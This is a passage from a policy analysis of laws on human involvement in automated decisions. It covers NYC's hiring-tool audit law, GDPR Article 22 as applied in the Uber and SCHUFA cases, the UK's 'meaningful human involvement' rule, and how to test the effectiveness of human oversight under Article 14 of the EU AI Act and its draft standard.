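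Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. One had published an audit with a long disclaimer explaining why its tool was not covered. Others told applicants that they did not rely solely on automated tools, but that alone does not exempt them, because the law also covers a tool that is given more weight than any other criterion. Another company had stopped using its tools for jobs in New York. Some of the 23 may have been right, but the law does not require an employer that considers itself exempt to record or report its reasons. IEC 61508, by contrast, requires developers who omit a highly recommended technique to document why.

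Employers have a financial reason to read the definition narrowly. The researchers put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year. A discrimination lawsuit can cost far more, and publishing a low impact ratio could give plaintiffs evidence. Of the 386 ratios in the published reports, only nine were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then kept it private. The figures are what one would expect if employers published only favourable results, though the researchers cannot prove that they do.

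*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) describes employers as having "unfettered discretion" over whether the law covers them. This is a slight overstatement because the city could dispute an employer's reading of the law, though it would first have to find out how the employer uses the tool.

### The Comptroller's audit

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review that found the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had checked the published material of 32 companies and identified one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook for these checks. Washington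 Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) reports that the department had also seldom asked the city's technology office for help in deciding whether a tool was covered.

The department relied mainly on complaints and received very few. One reason may be that 75 per cent of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. But even if every call had gone through, applicants would have had little to report, because they cannot see how much weight a recruiter gave to a score.

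The city agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to handle complaints better, train staff and write procedures, and said it would interview companies and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. The interviews and demonstrations could make the most difference, because an inspector who watches a recruiter work through a list of applicants can judge how much the score matters, which can't be learned from a website.

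Enforcement may also become tougher under Sam Levine, the department's commissioner since early 2026. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) notes that the department has more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. More inspectors would find more employers who misapply the three-part test, but an employer that weighs three criteria equally would still pass it.

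### Article 22 and the word "solely"

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A refusal of credit or the loss of a job can qualify. Companies may make such decisions only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented, and they generally have to let the person ask for human intervention and contest the result. These protections do not apply if a human was sufficiently involved in the decision, although the rest of the GDPR still does.

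Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, argue that the vast majority of AI systems probably fall outside Article 22 for this reason, and that the public may learn little about what the humans involved do. They see the same incentive in the EU's now withdrawn proposal for an AI Liability Directive, which excluded systems in which a human played a role. A company could benefit from saying it had a "human in the loop" without explaining what that person did.

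"Solely" could mean that no person took part. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) offers a way to make that reading exact. It defines a human as in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without that person's contribution. A clerk who must sign every refusal is in the loop, however routine the signature. A supervisor who can stop a refusal that would otherwise go ahead is outside the main process and can only correct it. An auditor can tell the two apart by leaving the person out and checking whether the system still issues decisions.

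This test establishes whether the person is necessary, but not whether they influence the result. The clerk may sign 200 refusals an hour without opening a file. Baum and Laux therefore also require that the person be able to intervene effectively. They also point out that two people in the same position may differ in whether they form their own judgement or see the case only through the system.

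Europe's data protection authorities judge human involvement by whether the person influences the result. In joint guidelines revised in 2018, they said that a company cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. If an employee routinely applies a program's results without actually influencing them, the decision is still solely automated. Oversight must be more than "a token gesture". The person overseeing the decision needs the authority and competence to change it, and should consider all the relevant data. The company should also record how far people are involved, and at what stage.

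An assessor can check some of this from documents and software. Job descriptions and system permissions show who has the authority to change a decision, and the reviewer's screen shows which data they can see. Competence is harder to judge. The guidelines give no measure of "actual influence", such as a minimum time per case or a rate at which reviewers depart from the program's recommendation.

A minimum reversal rate would be a poor measure anyway. Suppose a reviewer accepts 995 of a program's 1,000 recommendations. If the program made five mistakes and the reviewer corrected exactly those, the review was perfect. If it made 100, at least 95 got through. A reviewer could also meet the minimum by reversing decisions at random, which would influence outcomes but protect nobody. Article 22 concerns only how far a human was involved, whereas Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires oversight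 to be effective.

The EU and New York tests can also have different outcomes for the same recruiter. If a program's score counts for half of the result and the recruiter's careful reading of the application counts for a third, the New York law applies because the score outweighs every other factor. Article 22 probably does not apply, because the recruiter has real influence on the result.

### Uber's drivers and a "symbolic" review

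In 2020, several drivers in Britain and Portugal took the ride-hailing company Uber to court in Amsterdam, where it has its European headquarters. Uber had deactivated their accounts after its systems detected what it considered fraud. Uber argued that the decisions were not solely automated because employees in a specialist risk team had investigated each case. A district court accepted this in 2021.

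In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion. It was not satisfied that the employees had really influenced the decisions and described their part as little more than a "purely symbolic act". Uber therefore had to give drivers information about how the automated decisions worked.

Two courts considered much the same account of the same review process and disagreed about whether it counted as human involvement. "Solely" therefore did not meet the definition of an auditable requirement, even with the authorities' guidelines to help interpret it. Under the appeal ruling, companies need evidence of what a review team's members did, as well as proof that the team exists. The ruling does not specify how much evidence Uber would have needed to win.

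### SCHUFA and the score that decides

The EU's Court of Justice gave its first major interpretation of Article 22 in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt and sells the score to banks and other companies. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it calculated her score. The agency explained the method in general terms but kept the details secret. It argued that it made no decisions, because the lender decided whether to grant the loan.

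If the Court had agreed, the woman could not have got an explanation of her score from either company. The lender that made the decision did not know how the score worked, and SCHUFA, which did know, had officially decided nothing. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases.

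Under the ruling, the legal test is the score's effect, even if a person at the bank is involved. The ruling also places duties on the company that built the scoring system. Local Law 144 places duties only on employers, although *Null Compliance* found that most employers lease their tools and that employers and their auditors usually lack direct access to the underlying software and training data.

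"Draws strongly" is still vague. An auditor could calculate what share of low-scoring applicants a bank rejects, but the Court did not say whether 80 per cent would be enough. A high figure might also mean that the bank's staff had assessed the applicants independently and decided to reject them.

### "Meaningful human involvement" in the UK

The UK kept the GDPR's wording after leaving the EU, then changed it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new rules, in force since February 2026, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. This puts the regulators' idea into the statute, but the Act does not define "meaningful". It only requires companies to consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person.

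Companies may now make most solely automated decisions without meeting one of the GDPR's three exceptions, although restrictions remain for sensitive data such as health records. They must still inform people, let them make representations and contest the decision, and provide human intervention on request. Companies therefore now have less to gain from pretending that a human reviewed a decision.

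Wilson and colleagues note that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, had already insisted that human input must be "meaningful". In its guidance on AI, as it stood in 2025, the ICO expects reviewers to weigh up and interpret a system's recommendation, consider additional factors, and have the authority and competence to go against it. If reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated. This is more useful to an auditor than the statute because it makes a high rate of agreement a reason to ask for evidence, without setting a quota for disagreement. But the ICO gives no figure for "routinely" and does not specify what would prove a genuine assessment. In June 2025 it announced that it would revise its guidance on automated decisions and prepare a statutory code of practice.

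The Act also lets ministers make regulations specifying when human involvement is, or is not, meaningful. They could decide, for example, that review by someone who cannot see the applicant's file never counts as meaningful. Companies would then know how the law treats such reviews without waiting for a court case.

### Should the courts supply the definition?

The phrase "based solely on automated processing" was in the EU's 1995 data protection directive, 28 years before the SCHUFA judgment. In the meantime, companies had to decide for themselves what it meant, and those that got it wrong might never have found out.

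Still, there is a good case for letting judges decide what counts as human involvement. A legislator in 1995 who wanted a testable rule might have required a named employee to approve every decision. Uber's risk team could have met that rule with a few clicks. The legislator would probably not have foreseen one company calculating a score and another acting on it. Judges could examine how each process worked and whether the people in it affected the decision. New York's department did write a testable rule, and an employer can escape it by adjusting the weights on a form.

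But courts can do this only when somebody brings a case. The Uber drivers knew they had lost their accounts, and a union supported them. A rejected job applicant usually doesn't know that a program ranked the applications, let alone how much the recruiter relied on it. *Null Compliance* adds that Local Law 144 doesn't give applicants the right to sue under it themselves. A legal term is likely to stay vague when the people affected can't see how a decision was made.

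The study mainly proposes that laws stop using human involvement to decide who is covered. A law could apply to any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, whatever the employer says it does with the result. Illinois has moved toward this approach. Since January 2026, employers there may not use AI in employment decisions if the effect is discriminatory, and they must tell employees when they use it, though the state has postponed the detailed rules on notice. Coverage under Connecticut's law will still depend on how much a tool influences the decision. According to Washington Legal Foundation, from October 2027 it will cover tools whose output is a "substantial factor" in an employment decision, a phrase open to the same arguments as "substantially assist".

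A broader scope would remove one reason for employers to rely less on the tool, because an employer that barely glances at a score would have to pay for the same audit as one that follows it blindly. The researchers acknowledge that the exemption may encourage employers to leave more of the decision to people. A legislator who wants to keep that incentive could require exempt employers to file a short statement of how they use the score, supported by records of individual decisions. An inspector could then compare the statement with what recruiters do.

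## The EU AI Act: writing a standard for human oversight

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes human involvement compulsory for high-risk AI systems, whereas companies can avoid some other laws on automated decisions by involving people more in those decisions. Article 14 requires companies to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, but the Act doesn't define "effectively". Legislators left the technical detail to the European standards bodies, which published a draft standard on human oversight in August 2026, more than three years after the Commission first requested one.

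Under the Act, an AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products or is used in a listed field such as education, hiring, credit scoring or asylum. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a Commission estimate that 5 to 15 per cent of AI systems on the EU market qualify. The Act uses "provider" for the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, and "deployer" for the organisation that uses it.

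### Article 14, clause by clause

| Paragraph | What it demands | How an assessor could check it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A design and interface that let people oversee the system effectively while it is in use | Inspect the interface; test with people whether oversight works |
| 2 | Oversight that aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | Judge how much remaining risk is acceptable |
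| 3 | Measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use" | Judge whether the measures are strict enough |
| 4(a) | Overseers can understand the system's capacities and limits, and detect anomalies | Test with people |
| 4(b) | Overseers can remain aware of automation bias | Test with people |
| 4(c) | Overseers can interpret the output correctly | Test with people |
| 4(d) | Overseers can decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Inspect the software and the overseers' authority |
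| 4(e) | Overseers can intervene or stop the system in a safe state | Inspect and operate the stop function |
| 5 | Two people separately confirm a biometric match before anyone acts on it | Inspect the software and the logs |

All of paragraph 4 applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", so an assessor has to make a value judgement even about the stop button.

### Stop buttons and second reviewers

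An inspector can test a stop button by pressing it, but the system also has to halt in a safe state, which somebody has to define for each product. Switching off a program that ranks job applicants is harmless, but a patient who depends on an insulin pump can become dangerously ill within hours if it stops. Once the provider has specified the safe state, engineers can test whether the system reaches it, much as they test an emergency shutdown in a chemical plant.

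An auditor can find the functions in paragraph 4(d) on a screen just as easily, and can check the job description to see whether the overseer may use them, but neither check shows whether the overseer ever does. The Amsterdam appeal court found that Uber's risk team played an almost purely symbolic part in the decisions, although the team supposedly had the power to overrule the company's fraud software.

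Paragraph 5 contains the only number in Article 14. It covers remote biometric identification, such as comparing a face on camera with a database to find out who the person is. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. The software can withhold the match until both reviewers have entered a verdict, and an inspector can test this control by trying to bypass it.

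Showing that the two reviews are independent is harder. The program's false matches tend to be between people who look alike, and the resemblance that caused the error may also mislead both reviewers. The rule also has a large exception. EU or national law can waive the second reviewer in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a person can lose their freedom because of a false match.

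### Understanding, interpretation and awareness

Suppose a credit program gives an applicant a score of 80. One loan officer may think the applicant has an 80 per cent chance of repaying, and another that the applicant is a better risk than 80 per cent of customers. Even if the manual explains the score clearly, an assessor can find out whether officers understand it only by having some of them interpret real outputs.

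Existing lists of checks offer little help in writing a standard for human oversight. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) collects ways to verify the Act's main requirements and sorts them into controls, which examine processes and safeguards, and tests, which measure behaviour. Five of the seven checks for technical robustness are tests, but all seven for human oversight are controls, such as confirming that an operator can take over at any time. Another of these controls is to assess whether operators can supervise the system and intervene when necessary, which nobody can establish from documents alone. The list isn't meant to be exhaustive, but it suggests that engineers have better methods for testing software under stress than for testing the people who oversee it.

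Awareness of automation bias is the most unusual of these requirements. The legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. The Act requires only that overseers can "remain aware" of the bias, so a provider might conclude that a warning in the manual is enough.

Laux and Ruschemeier reject that reading. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so in their view a provider has to assess whether its measures make people aware. They also argue that if overseers over-rely on the system, this could be evidence that the provider failed in its duty. The first argument is convincing, but the second needs more care because people can know about a bias and still have it, just as the drivers on the test track hit the obstacle even though researchers had explained the car's limits to them.

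Automation bias would be difficult to prove. A court usually examines one failure, but a single wrong decision rarely shows bias, since the overseer might have made the same mistake without the program. Researchers could re-enact the work as an experiment, but this would be expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to rely on psychologists, who could review the instructions that overseers received and look for signs of inattention in the time stamps of their decisions, though two psychologists could easily disagree.

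Article 14 also mentions automation bias but not the opposite error, in which people distrust an algorithm even when it is more accurate than they are. A provider worried about fines could fill the screen with warnings that the system may be unreliable, leading overseers to reject many correct outputs. This would harm the deployer and the people affected by its decisions. Yet the design would score well on a test for automation bias that counted only the system errors overseers missed.

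### How much oversight is enough?

Suppose a public authority uses a program to recommend how much aid a family should receive. One assessor may think oversight is commensurate with the risk only if an official reads every file. Another may accept a check of one file in 20, because families can appeal. The two assessors could agree on every fact about the program and still reach different verdicts.

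Experiments can narrow the dispute without settling it. If officials who read every file miss 10 per cent of the program's wrongful refusals, somebody still has to decide whether that is tolerable and how much to spend reducing it. The US nuclear regulator made a similar decision when it chose 0.1 per cent of existing risks as its safety goal. Article 14 contains no such figure and doesn't specify who should choose one.

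### Duties divided between provider and deployer

Article 14 puts its duties on the provider, consistent with EU product safety law, which focuses on companies that sell products. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

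Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this division doesn't match the causes of automation bias. Psychologists have linked the bias to interface design, tiredness, workload, task difficulty, training and whether people have to answer for their decisions. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, and the deployer controls most of the rest. But the Act mentions automation bias only among the provider's duties.

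For example, a provider might sell a hiring program with an excellent interface and clear warnings. An employer then gives each recruiter 400 applications to review in an eight-hour day, which leaves 72 seconds for each. The recruiters have the training and authority that Article 26 requires, but little choice but to follow the program's ranking. Even if the provider could prove that people oversee the program well in good conditions, an inspector could learn almost nothing from that proof about oversight in this office.

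Laux and Ruschemeier would close the gap by reading the two articles together. They argue that if legislators thought automation bias important enough to name, the "necessary support" in Article 26 should include whatever the deployer can do about it. This is a plausible reading, but the employer can't use it to work out whether 400 applications are too many, or whether 200 would be.

Some providers can avoid Article 14. One exemption from the high-risk category covers programs that look for patterns in decisions people have already made, provided the program isn't meant to replace or influence those decisions without proper human review. The provider decides whether its program qualifies. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a reviewer may still defer to such a program, and the rules against automation bias won't apply because the system isn't officially high-risk. They suggest that providers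 should have to consider automation bias before claiming the exemption.

Complying with Article 14 doesn't guarantee that a company complies with the GDPR. After the SCHUFA judgment, a bank could buy a system that meets Article 14, train its staff as Article 26 requires, and still be making automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR if the staff draw strongly on the system's score.

### The contents of the draft standard

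A working group of JTC 21, the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC, is responsible for prEN 18229-3, the draft standard on human oversight. DIN, the German standards body, published the English text on 7 August 2026, with comments due by 7 October. The draft costs at least €105.20, but anyone can read its list of clauses in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). According to a public abstract, StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the document is mainly for organisations in any sector that put AI systems on the market or into service.

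| Clause titles in the draft | Part of Article 14 they seem to address |
|---|---|
| Identification of risk scenarios; reaction timeframe; technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention; overload and conflict | Paragraphs 2 and 3 |
| Retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring measures | Paragraph 3 |
| Conditions for deployer-implemented measures; limitations on residual risk | Paragraph 3, on measures left to the deployer |
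| Awareness of automation bias; testing for automation bias | Paragraph 4(b) |
| Output interpretation support; training material | Paragraphs 4(a) and 4(c) |
| Disregard; override; reverse; safe state transition | Paragraphs 4(d) and 4(e) |
| Technical prevention of unreviewed identification outputs; reviewer independence; reviewer competency | Paragraph 5 |

The titles show that the committee took up problems that Article 14 doesn't mention. For instance, the draft has a clause on the reaction timeframe, although the Act contains no time limit.

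A clause on overload is just as necessary, because an overseer who responds to single alerts on time can still fall behind. Someone who handles an alert in three minutes may meet a five-minute limit, but 30 alerts in an hour require 90 minutes of work, and the queue grows until somebody ignores part of it.

Distinguishing the three categories of measure is useful because they seem to need different evidence. An overseer who waits for an alert resembles the nuclear operator, and an assessor can time the response. Someone who monitors a system continuously is closer to the driver of a level 2 car and has to notice the problem unaided. In a retrospective review, the decision has already taken effect, so finding the mistake and being able to undo the harm matter more than speed.

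The clause on testing for automation bias is the most promising, because it suggests a requirement that goes beyond awareness of the bias. But it is short. According to DIN's page numbers, it shares a single page with the start of three other clauses, whereas the rules on biometric review run to about two pages. A committee can state a pass mark in one sentence, but a test method that two laboratories would carry out in the same way usually takes more space, because it must specify who takes part, how many errors they face and whether they know that errors are coming.

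Even a very precise standard would solve only part of the problem. The presumption of conformity covers the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, which concern the system's design. It doesn't cover the deployer's duties under Article 26, so buying a fully conforming system wouldn't show that the employer with 400 applications per recruiter had met those duties.

### Planted errors in the Spanish guideline

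Companies that don't want to pay for the draft can read a free guideline from AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency. The agency developed it with companies and experts in a pilot programme, and last revised it in December 2025. AESIA offers it as non-binding help until the harmonised standards are ready.

Its most useful proposal is a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs to test whether people notice. In one example, a program that supports an insulin pump proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor has to spot the mistake, mark it and enter the right dose. Like the marked nail in the sawmill, the deliberate error tests what an overseer does rather than the instructions in the manual.

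AESIA would allow forced errors only in a test environment, because in live use they could lead to real errors. This restriction is sensible for insulin, but doctors who know they are in a test may check more carefully than they would on a busy afternoon. The guideline doesn't specify how many errors to plant, how many a doctor has to catch or what should happen to a doctor who misses them.

It also lists 32 documents that providers and deployers could keep as evidence. Sixteen concern the system's design and eight concern the manuals for its interface. Only one, the manual describing the function, concerns forced errors. None records how people performed in the test, so an inspector could receive the complete file without learning whether any doctor had ever caught a planted error.

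The guideline is firmer about when people should intervene. For high-risk systems, it usually recommends a human in the loop, who approves each action before it takes effect, and it advises caution about a human on the loop, who can only reverse actions afterwards. The draft standard includes a category for retrospective review, so the committee apparently accepts later intervention in some circumstances. The Spanish approach protects better against irreversible harm, but it is unworkable where decisions come too fast. For example, many automated insulin pumps adjust the dose every few minutes, which is too often for a doctor to approve each change.

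In either arrangement, AESIA wants the system to record what it proposed and what the person finally did. Auditors could use these records to calculate how often overseers depart from the system's proposals, but that rate alone is as poor a measure of oversight here as it is under Article 22.

### Missed deadlines and a delayed law

The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in May 2023, before legislators had settled the text of the Act, and gave them until April 2025. In September 2024 the two bodies reported significant delays. *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) replaced the first request to reflect the final Act and set a new deadline of 31 August 2025, ten weeks later, which CEN and CENELEC also missed.

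The 2025 request comes close to a demand for auditable requirements. Where applicable, the standards must include methods for verification, validation and testing, and "objectively verifiable criteria" for checking compliance. Human oversight is one of the ten subjects the request lists.

The committee first covered human oversight in the same draft as logging and transparency. *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems*, a February 2026 article from the German engineering association VDE, still described this joint draft. By August, human oversight had become a separate third part of the series. The committee can now finish one subject without waiting for the others, though the subjects still depend on each other, since an assessor needs logs to see what an overseer did.

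European standards normally go through a public enquiry, in which national bodies comment and vote, and then a formal vote on the revised text. In October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to finish the AI standards by the end of 2026. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), a draft that is approved in the enquiry can be published without the formal vote. The boards also asked for a small group of experts already active in the committee to finish six of the most delayed drafts.

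CEN and CENELEC defended the measures as temporary and said the working groups would still see each draft and the enquiry would remain open to everyone. But they also said that if a standard skips the formal vote, the committee will deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version. Suppose an expert pointed out in September 2026 that the clause on automation bias had no pass mark. If the boards let prEN 18229-3 skip the vote, providers could follow the first version for years before the committee corrected it. The Commission could still refuse to cite the standard, but that would leave providers without one again.

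Meanwhile, legislators postponed the rules for many high-risk systems. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, nine days before those rules were due to apply. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in fields listed in the Act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that one aim was to give companies access to standards and guidelines before they had to comply.

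The Commission had proposed linking the delay to whether the standards and other support were ready. Legislators chose fixed dates instead, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). With fixed dates, a slow committee can't delay the law. This matters because companies that would have to comply send experts to the committee. But the rules may apply before the standard exists, and each provider would then have to work out for itself what effective oversight means.

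Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says that Brussels has only gained time. Raposo objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, which a delay doesn't change. For human oversight, though, more time could help if the committee used it to develop and try out a test.

The first of the requested standards came out in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated that month. It covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises its work. The others were still in development. A process requirement was probably ready first because committees have written quality management standards for decades and can adapt them, but they have no established measure of how well a person oversees an AI system.

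### Who writes the standard

Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 about how the AI standards were being made. It said a few large companies dominated the work. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the minutes of meetings, and to make consultants declare which clients they represent.

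Outsiders can't easily check the charge of dominance, because the list of members and the minutes are not public. When the group asked for them, the Commission department responsible for AI replied that it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations and did not receive the minutes directly. Seven of its officials are registered as observers in JTC 21. CEN and CENELEC say the committee has the widest participation ever in European AI standardisation, including small companies, academics and civil society groups. Both descriptions could be true, since a committee can have many kinds of members and still depend on the companies that can afford to send people to every meeting.

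The European Commission told the Ombudsman that standardisation is a private activity, "market driven and consensus-based". The Commission monitors the work, but said it may not interfere in the technical content as long as it matches the law. Its observers explain the Act to the experts but don't write the text. About a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025.

The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. In her decision, summarised in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she accepted that the Commission holds the standards bodies to account and reviews the substance of standards before approving them. But she encouraged the Commission to press the bodies to open up their procedures, and repeated the call publicly two days later in the European Ombudsman's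 *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards, which form part of EU law. Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, noted in an April 2026 letter about the inquiry (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*) that the Court had not decided whether the same interest extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. These documents would help people who later have to interpret a standard. If the text says that overseers need "sufficient" time, the minutes might show whether the committee considered a specific number and, if so, why it rejected it.

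*Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) reports that the Commission has proposed a regulation to replace the 2012 one that governs European standards.

### Should a committee decide questions of fundamental rights?

Since 1985, EU product laws have generally set essential requirements and left the technical details to standards. This works well for requirements such as the strength of a ladder. But Article 14 also protects fundamental rights, such as freedom from discrimination, so a committee that sets how many wrongful refusals an overseer may miss also determines how much protection people get.

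Laux and Ruschemeier see a mismatch between two kinds of law. Product safety law assumes that people can measure harm and compare it with an acceptable level. Fundamental rights law requires judging whether an interference is proportionate in its context. In one of their examples, the provider of a hiring program promises an impact ratio, the measure that New York's auditors calculate, of at least 0.8. The program then selects three of ten women and four of ten men, a ratio of 0.75, so it fails the provider's own criterion. The employer may still consider the selection fair, and a European court would look at the circumstances without being bound by the 0.8 threshold.

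If a harmonised standard adopted that figure, two auditors would always agree on the calculation. But a program with a ratio of 0.85 would benefit from the presumption of conformity even if it rejected some women for a discriminatory reason, and an overseer might feel entitled to let it pass.

The European Commission (2025) acknowledged that including fundamental rights in a product safety law "might appear as a new challenge", but said that its request to the standards bodies stressed the need for expertise in fundamental rights, and that far more rights experts take part in this work than in other product safety standards. These experts should improve the standard, but their participation doesn't give the committee a mandate to decide how much risk other people should bear.

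The strongest argument for the committee is that the alternatives have problems too. Without a standard, each provider would decide alone what is proportionate, usually in private and with a financial interest in the answer. The Commission could write "common specifications" itself, an option the European Ombudsman raised in the inquiry. The Commission is more accountable than a committee, but it would probably need advice from many of the same experts.

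Laux and Ruschemeier accept standards mainly for practical reasons. They propose that the standard refer to the latest research on how people work with AI, which would keep it up to date and let it cover other biases. The most rigorous version would require an experiment for every oversight arrangement. They doubt that legislators or committees would impose that burden, and suggest a checklist reviewed by psychologists instead. Referring to the latest research would also make the standard harder to audit, because competent assessors may interpret the same unsettled literature differently. The committee could prevent this by also publishing a dated list of the methods it accepts.

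In 2025 they thought legislators were unlikely to amend the Act soon, which was one reason to work through standards. Legislators amended it a year later. Legislators could amend it again to specify who decides how often an overseer may fail, and leave the committee to specify how to measure the failure rate.

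## Measuring whether a human overseer catches errors

Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight to be effective. An assessor can check this by inspecting the oversight arrangements or by testing the overseers. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) compare the two approaches in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* and find problems with both.

An assessor can inspect the oversight arrangements with a checklist, checking whether the system has a stop button, whether someone has told the overseer that people tend to trust such systems too much, and whether the overseer has had adequate training. A checklist is inexpensive, but a company can satisfy every item while its overseers miss most of the errors. The list is also never clearly complete, because a committee could always add items, such as the skills an overseer needs or the longest permissible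 shift. It is not obvious how often an assessor should repeat the inspection.

In an experiment, overseers monitor a system for a set time while researchers record whether they notice wrong outputs, intervene when necessary and override the system correctly. This measures the oversight the law is meant to secure, but it costs money and requires people trained in psychology or a related field. Results from one workplace may not hold in another, and the company may have to repeat the experiment after a software update or a change of staff.

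Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with experiments, for example by running an experiment when a checklist gives no clear result. But a checklist can give a clear result without measuring whether the overseer catches errors. A company with a stop button and a signed training record would clearly pass, so the experiments would mostly be run at companies with disorganized paperwork. It would make more sense to test overseers wherever a missed error could do serious harm.

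### What a better checklist would cover

Most of the sample items restate Article 14. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start instead from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. In their account, an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold:

- **Causal power:** the overseer can change what the system does or what follows from it.
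- **Epistemic access:** the overseer knows enough to recognise a risk and to know what would avert it.
- **Self-control:** the overseer can decide on an action and carry it out, which someone who is badly short of sleep may be unable to do.
- **Fitting intentions:** the overseer wants to reduce the risk.

The last condition leads to checks that Article 14 does not suggest. A recruiter whose job is to invite only the best candidates may be reluctant to add people whom the program seems to have ranked unfairly low. If a company requires a written report after every override, its overseers have a reason not to override. An assessor can find both problems by reading job descriptions and office procedures.

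In its *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, lists twelve assumptions that it considers flawed, each with an example.

| Flawed assumption | Example |
|---|---|
| The system will operate only in the conditions it was designed for | In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky |
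| The system will hand over unusual cases to a person | A British medical chatbot failed to recognise signs of heart attacks |
| Automation does not influence human judgement | The accuracy of 27 radiologists fell significantly when an AI gave them wrong suggestions on mammograms |
| A decision is not automated if a person supervises it | Police in Durham, England, had the final say but often followed a program's risk rating |
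| Overseers have the authority to decide | An advisory group could not change the algorithm that set British exam grades in 2020 |
| People and machines work better together | Pilots struggled to override MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX |
| Overseers have suitable means to override the system | Polish job-centre advisers could reclassify job seekers, but had heavy workloads, and some managers discouraged it |
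| Explanations improve oversight | In an experiment with 220 clinicians, wrong advice with simple explanations led to worse choices of antidepressant |
| Oversight can make up for a poor system | Doctors often lacked the time or knowledge to challenge unsafe advice from IBM's Watson for Oncology |
| Overseers know what to do | Judges and police in the Basque Country lacked training in a tool that predicts partner violence |
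| Overseers are able to do the task | The safety driver of an Uber test car was watching a television show when the car killed a pedestrian in 2018 |
| Overseers have fitting intentions | Australian officials had targets that rewarded issuing many welfare debt notices, whether or not they were accurate |

Several of these arrangements would have passed a simple checklist. The Polish advisers, for instance, had formal authority to override the program. But the EDPS chose most of the examples because oversight had failed, so they show how oversight can fail but not how often it does.

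Even a checklist with all of these items would not settle whether oversight is effective. Sterz and colleagues require an overseer to have "sufficient" knowledge and causal power, and they leave "sufficient" vague on purpose because a factory robot and an admissions program need different kinds of oversight. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and do not try to define how much is enough.

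### Hits, misses and false alarms

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines the effectiveness of oversight as how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. The paper describes three levels of ambition for the overseer: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, or working with it so well that the two together outperform either alone. The tests for nuclear operators and drivers of level 3 cars deal with taking over. Recruiters, doctors and benefits officers who review a program's outputs mostly have to detect errors.

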